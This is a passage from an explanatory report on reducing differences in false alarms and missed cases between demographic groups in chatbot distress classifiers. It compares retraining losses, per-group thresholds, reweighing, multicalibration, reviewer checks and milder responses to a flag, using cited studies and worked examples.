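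Discarding data to balance the groups, known as sub-sampling, has a similar drawback. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports a test on audio from DAIC-WOZ, the interviews that Junias and colleagues used. Sub-sampling cut the gap in F1 between women and men from 0.06 to 0.01, but men's F1 rose by less than 0.01 while women's fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Collecting more data avoids that loss, though Rai and colleagues' results for Black users suggest that it may not be enough.

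### Training for equal errors

A developer can also change what the model tries to minimise during training. Junias and colleagues tried two such changes on the fine-tuned model that had missed every depressed Hispanic participant. Worst-group loss calculates the model's average error separately for each group and trains the model to reduce whichever is highest. Fairness-regularised loss keeps the ordinary error and adds a penalty proportional to the largest difference between any two groups:

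total loss = ordinary loss + λ × largest gap between groups' losses,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. The table gives the results by race, with false positive rates recovered from recall and balanced accuracy as before.

| Training method | Recall: Black / Hispanic / white | Derived false positive rate: Black / Hispanic / white |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% / 0% / 71% | 4% / 0% / 20% |
| Worst-group loss | 74% / 88% / 63% | 29% / 31% / 33% |
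| Fairness-regularised loss | 98% / 100% / 98% | 85% / 84% / 84% |

The fairness-regularised model scored 0.996 out of 1 for Black and white participants on the paper's fairness measure, which compares only recall. It reached that score by flagging about 84% of the people in every group who were not depressed. A classifier that flagged everybody would score 1 and would also satisfy equalised odds, since Hardt and colleagues note that any constant decision does. Junias and colleagues may have made this worse by choosing the λ that gave the smallest recall gap, because flagging nearly everyone shrinks that gap. An audit of a corrected classifier therefore has to report each group's rates as well as the differences between them.

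Worst-group loss did better, but the improvement looks smaller once false positives are counted. For Black participants, recall rose by 28 points and the false positive rate by 25, so balanced accuracy barely moved (0.71 to 0.72). Lowering the threshold could have had much the same effect. White participants had more misses and more false alarms. Only the Hispanic group clearly improved, and it included just three depressed people. A false positive rate of 29% would mean about 290,000 false flags in a million chat conversations.

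The results by gender are similar. With worst-group loss, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 32% for men and from 8% to 35% for women. With the fairness-regularised loss, it rose above 60% for both. For this comparison the researchers also cut the data to 76 people, 19 in each combination of gender and depression, so the loss function may not explain the whole change.

Both methods need to know which group each training text comes from. To get around this, Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, trained one model on two related tasks and applied a fairness penalty only to the task whose data recorded demographics. Fairness also improved on the other task, because the two tasks share most of the model. The penalty covers both recall and false alarms, which is a better target than recall alone. They tested the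 method on hospital notes, product reviews and tweets, but not on distress. A company could try it by pairing its chats, which have no demographic labels, with a related task whose data comes from a consenting panel that gave its demographics. Nobody knows whether the benefit would carry over to something as rare as suicide risk.

With a large language model, a developer can change the instructions. Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of linguistic signs of depression, and in another version also told it to treat people equally regardless of gender, race or other protected characteristics. With three example interviews, the fairness instruction produced identical recall for men and women (76%) and a perfect 1.00 on the study's measure. But the derived false positive rates were 38% for men and 22% for women, slightly worse than the plain prompt's 35% and 19%. With five examples,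 they rose to 58% and 49%.

The list of signs may be part of the cause, since false alarms also rose sharply when the prompt had the list and five examples but no fairness instruction. The list includes frequent use of "I", which Rai and colleagues linked to depression in white users but not in Black users. Neither prompt consistently reduced the differences by race.

Instructions also affect models differently. When Haider and colleagues told models to avoid bias in answers about mental-health conditions, Llama 4's bias score for those conditions fell to 0.02, but Jamba 1.6's rose from 0.34 to 0.52. A prompt that helps one model therefore needs to be retested whenever the model changes.

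### A separate threshold for each group

A company can change the threshold for one group without changing the model. This works well if the classifier scores a whole group too high but still ranks its members correctly. Suppose that scores for people who are well and people at risk form two bell curves, and that the threshold gives group A a 1% false positive rate and 90% recall. If group B's dialect adds 0.3 standard deviations to every score, group B has a 2.1% false positive rate and 94% recall at the same threshold. Raising group B's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations makes both rates equal to group A's.

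Lowering the threshold for a group with lower recall works badly if the classifier has trouble telling who in that group is at risk. Suppose groups A and B both have a 1% false positive rate, but recall is 90% in group A and only 75% in group B. Raising group B's recall to 90% would mean lowering its threshold until its false positive rate was 4.3%. In a million group B conversations, 1,500 of them with people at risk, that would find 225 more of those people and add about 33,000 false flags.

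Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose thresholds that achieve equalised odds. Each group has a set of achievable pairs of recall and false positive rate, and their method picks the pair with the lowest expected loss among those all groups can reach. Sometimes one group can reach that pair only if the system chooses at random between two thresholds, which would be hard to explain to the family of someone whose message it ignored. Equalising recall alone never requires randomness. They argue that their criterion makes the decision-maker bear the losses from poor classification and so gives it a reason to improve. That fits a bank, which loses money on bad loans, but when a distress classifier fails to flag a message, much of the harm falls on the user.

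Improving one rate also worsens another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold nearly equalizes the error rates and cuts that group's missed cases from 52.6% to 26.6%. But it almost triples the group's false positive rate, to 26.9%, and lowers its precision from 68.5% to 53.9%.

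The largest test on mental-health data is *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024). It used survey and health data, but no text, from four populations, the largest with 461,033 people. It compared five corrections in 32 combinations of model, dataset and characteristic, scoring each on balanced accuracy and the gap in recall between groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group did best in 18 combinations, and reweighing did best in 12. Removing the characteristic from the data never did best, because other variables carry the same information.

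The threshold method that scored best was the researchers' own, and the score does not count gaps in false positive rates. The method raises recall for the worse-served groups but also produces more false alarms among them. The researchers consider this trade-off suitable for primary care, where a clinician can correct a mistaken flag. By the same reasoning, the method suits a chatbot that shows a helpline banner better than one that alerts a parent.

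Reweighing gives each training example a weight of

P(label) ÷ P(label, given group),

so that the label becomes equally common in every group. If 20% of women and 10% of men in a balanced dataset are depressed, each depressed man counts 1.5 times and each depressed woman 0.75 times. In one survey, this cut the recall gap between income groups from 25 points to 9. The cost is that the model no longer learns a difference in base rates that may be real.

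### Objections to treating groups differently

Adjusting each group's threshold after training requires the system to know a user's group whenever it scores a message. If a company inferred autism as accurately as in the earlier example, more than half of the people given the "autistic" threshold would not be autistic. Ignoring the group avoids that problem, but *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that equal error rates usually require rules that differ by group.

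The legal objection to separate cut-offs is that two people who type the same words would be treated differently because of their race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. That rule does not cover chatbots, and it is unclear how far other anti-discrimination laws would apply to a helpline banner. An example from medicine partly answers the objection. AUDIT-C, a common alcohol questionnaire, typically has a cut-off of four points for men and three for women, because the same answers imply different risks. But patients usually know that a clinic has recorded their sex, while chatbot users may not know that the company has guessed their ethnicity.

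European data law poses a more practical obstacle to thresholds based on ethnicity or neurotype. Under Article 4a of the AI Act, a company must delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, but these thresholds would need the data for as long as the classifier ran. A threshold for each language avoids most of these difficulties because the system can recognise the language from the message itself.

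The ethical objection is that corrections can level down, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, define as achieving equality by making better-served groups worse off when this helps no one else. For example, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes models that predict who will drop out of treatment for opioid addiction. Separate thresholds for Black and white patients cut the gap in false positive rates to between 0.6 and 3.1 percentage points in three of the four models, but in some cases the rates got worse for both groups.

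Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. A company might require at least 80% recall and at most a 1.5% false positive rate. In the invented audit, group A already meets both limits and group B fails only on recall (75%), so the company would work on group B's recall and change nothing for group A. An egalitarian could object that a large gap can remain even when both groups meet the minimum. When the error is a missed suicide risk, that seems less bad than losing correct flags in one group to match the other.

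### Correcting scores group by group

Multicalibration keeps a single threshold and corrects the scores. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains that it requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. A developer typically starts with a trained classifier and looks for a group whose scores are wrong within some range. Suppose only 4% of the dialect speakers given a risk score of 10% are at risk. The developer lowers those scores to 4%, leaves the group's accurate scores alone, and repeats the search until no large errors remain.

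This answers much of the legal objection, because people with the same estimated risk get the same response. The groups can also be kinds of writing, such as jokes, fiction or messages in Bengali, which the system can detect without knowing who the user is. A correction for autistic users would still require knowing who is autistic.

The developer must choose the groups in advance, and the calculation can be slow when there are many of them, as *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out. Labeling chats probably costs more than the calculation. Checking a 10% score to within three percentage points takes about 385 reviewed chats, so ten groups with five score ranges each would need more than 19,000, or fewer if the groups overlap. If the reviewers misread a dialect, the corrected scores will repeat their mistake.

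The technique works at scale. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that a multicalibration method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard way of calibrating all scores at once, on 24 of 27 models in live tests. None of this evidence concerns distress, and multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates. It would leave the unequal rates of the calibrated classifier described earlier unchanged.

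### Reviewing the flags

Second-stage review can remove most false alarms, but it can also create a disparity that the classifier doesn't have. The final false positive rate is the classifier's rate multiplied by the share of false flags that reviewers approve. Final recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of true flags they approve. Suppose the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate for both group A and group B, and reviewers approve 90% of true flags in both. If they also approve 10% of group A's false flags and 30% of group B's, perhaps because they misread group B's humour, the final false positive rate is 0.1% for group A and 0.3% for group B, while recall is 81% for both.

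| Per million conversations, 1,500 at risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False flags from the classifier | 9,985 | 9,985 |
| False flags that reviewers let through | 10% | 30% |
| Final false alerts | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Final false positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Final recall | 81% | 81% |
| Final precision | 55% | 29% |

Apart from the lost recall, both groups are better off with review than with the classifier alone, but well people in group B now face three times as many alerts as those in the other group. An audit of the classifier alone would find nothing wrong. The company would need to check the reviewers' decisions by group, for example by adding chats with known answers to their queue, and have people who know the dialect read the disputed chats.

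If the second reviewer is a language model, the choice of model affects how many items are flagged. For *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models judged whether each of 3,000 items showed a crisis. They disagreed on only 204, but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude would raise the number of flags on these items by about half.

Adding stages brings limited improvement for the extra computation. Karnam and Joshi's three-stage system needed about 77 model calls per forum post and did barely better than a single call. When the researchers allowed each stage only 50 calls, the system passed every post to a human.

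Reviewers who read a summary instead of the chat may inherit the summariser's bias. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment by Rickman, who swapped the pronouns and gendered terms in 617 long-term care records and changed nothing else. In its summaries, Google's Gemma described a man's cognitive decline and fracture risk in objective language but described the same facts about a woman as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this gap. Switching models, or showing reviewers the original words, would be an easy correction.

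### Changing what happens after a flag

If a company cannot improve the classifier quickly, it can make the classifier's mistakes less harmful. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the following changes narrows a gap between groups, so the figures here are invented.

The chatbot could first ask a clarifying question. If 80% of people flagged by mistake explain themselves and the system accepts their answers, the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. But if 20% of the people at risk deny being at risk, recall falls from 90% to 72%. Denial is common, as Tsui and colleagues' study of teenagers showed, so a denial should stop an alert to a parent but leave the helpline on screen. The question should also be worded plainly, since autistic adults struggled to interpret "someday" in a suicide questionnaire.

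A milder default response helps for a similar reason. If a small helpline link replaces a banner that fills the screen, a mistaken flag burdens the user less, and the company can keep the low threshold that catches more people.

Reserving stronger steps for higher scores reduces the number of people harmed, though not necessarily the ratio between groups. In the bell-curve example, the false positive rate was 1% for group A and 2.1% for group B. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of group A, group B's rate would be about 0.26%. The gap would shrink from 1.1 percentage points to 0.16, but group B's members would go from 2.1 to 2.6 times as likely as group A's to get a false alert. A company that reported only ratios would therefore seem to have made things worse.

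The threshold for an alert should also allow for parents who might react badly. With the invented values used earlier, alerting a supportive parent was worthwhile when the risk was above 9%. If the company can't tell which parents are hostile, the threshold rises to 14% when one in ten is hostile and 31% when four in ten are. Even the higher threshold is an average across supportive and hostile parents, so letting teenagers name another trusted adult would protect them better.

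Letting users contest a flag helps mainly if they can do so before anyone else learns of it. Trusted Contact's advance notice to the user would be a natural place for this option. A successful challenge could also remove the episode from the notes that a system carries into later chats. However, the number of challenges can be a misleading measure of errors. If 20% of wrongly flagged users in group A object but only 5% in group B do, perhaps because group B's users are less confident writing in English, the company will see four times as many errors in group A even when the true numbers are equal. Retraining on those complaints would then reduce false alarms mainly for the group that complains more.

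Users could also supply context in advance, such as "I write crime novels" or "when I say I'm dying, I mean the noise is too much". This carries a risk, because Wohn and colleagues found that a single sentence disclosing autism changed the advice models gave. Several of their autistic interviewees preferred to describe relevant traits instead of giving a label, and some wanted a menu where they could enter those traits. One liked temporary chats because a disclosure there wouldn't shape later answers.

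Describing traits does not guarantee neutral treatment, though. Stating a stereotypical trait rather than its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, while disclosing autism did so in 36. The first comparison was bound to produce larger differences because it was between opposites, but the advice still clearly depended on what users said about themselves.

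A company could limit the side effects by sending the context only to the distress classifier, not to the model that writes the replies. It should then score the same messages with and without the context to check that only the scores for the intended phrases change. The context must not turn off detection, because a novelist can become suicidal, but it could reasonably stop an ambiguous phrase from triggering an alert while still allowing a banner.

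### Matching the correction to the cause

A gap in false positive rates can have several causes, and correcting for the wrong one can do harm. For instance, raising the threshold for a group whose danger signs the classifier already misses would leave more people in that group without help.

| Likely cause | What an audit would show | Correction to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters misread the group | Raters from inside and outside the group disagree | Relabel with raters who know the group, then retrain | Skilled labour |
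| A style of writing raises every score | Higher recall as well as more false alarms; rewriting a message changes its score | More harmless examples in that style, or multicalibration | Many reviewed chats |
| The classifier can't recognise the group's danger signs | More false alarms and lower recall | New data and signals; milder responses meanwhile | Time |
| True cases are more common in the group | Scores are calibrated, but false alarms are higher | Leave the scores alone and make a false flag less costly | The gap remains |
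| Reviewers misread the group | Equal rates before review, unequal rates after | Check and retrain reviewers | Staff time |
| Alerts do more harm in some homes | Equal error rates, unequal consequences | Choice of contact and a higher bar for alerts | Some useful alerts lost |

After choosing a correction, a company can run the new classifier alongside the old one for a few weeks while only the old one triggers responses. The two will agree on most conversations, so clinicians need to read only a sample of those where they differ. For example, if the new version drops 3,000 of group B's flags and clinicians find that four of a sample of 200 were correct, the change would lose about 60 true cases, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 150. The company can then decide whether about 2,940 fewer false alarms justify missing those cases, or whether to keep a banner for those conversations and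 drop only the stronger response.

An evaluation of a correction should compare both false positive and false negative rates, since they can change independently. *The Voice of Equity* (2026), which tested corrections to speech-based screening for cognitive impairment, found that changes in false positive rates often differed from changes in recall. The evaluation should also check groups that the correction didn't target. Dang and colleagues found that reducing bias for one characteristic frequently increased it for another, particularly when developers had simply deleted the first characteristic from the data.

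The checks have to continue after launch, because slang changes, users learn which phrases bring up a banner, and a new version of the chatbot may prompt people to write differently. A monthly count of flags by group will reveal a sudden shift with little effort, and reviewing a sample of 200 flags per group can then show whether the extra flags are mistakes. Recall needs a slower check against known cases, because a classifier that starts missing one group's distress will produce fewer flags and fewer complaints.
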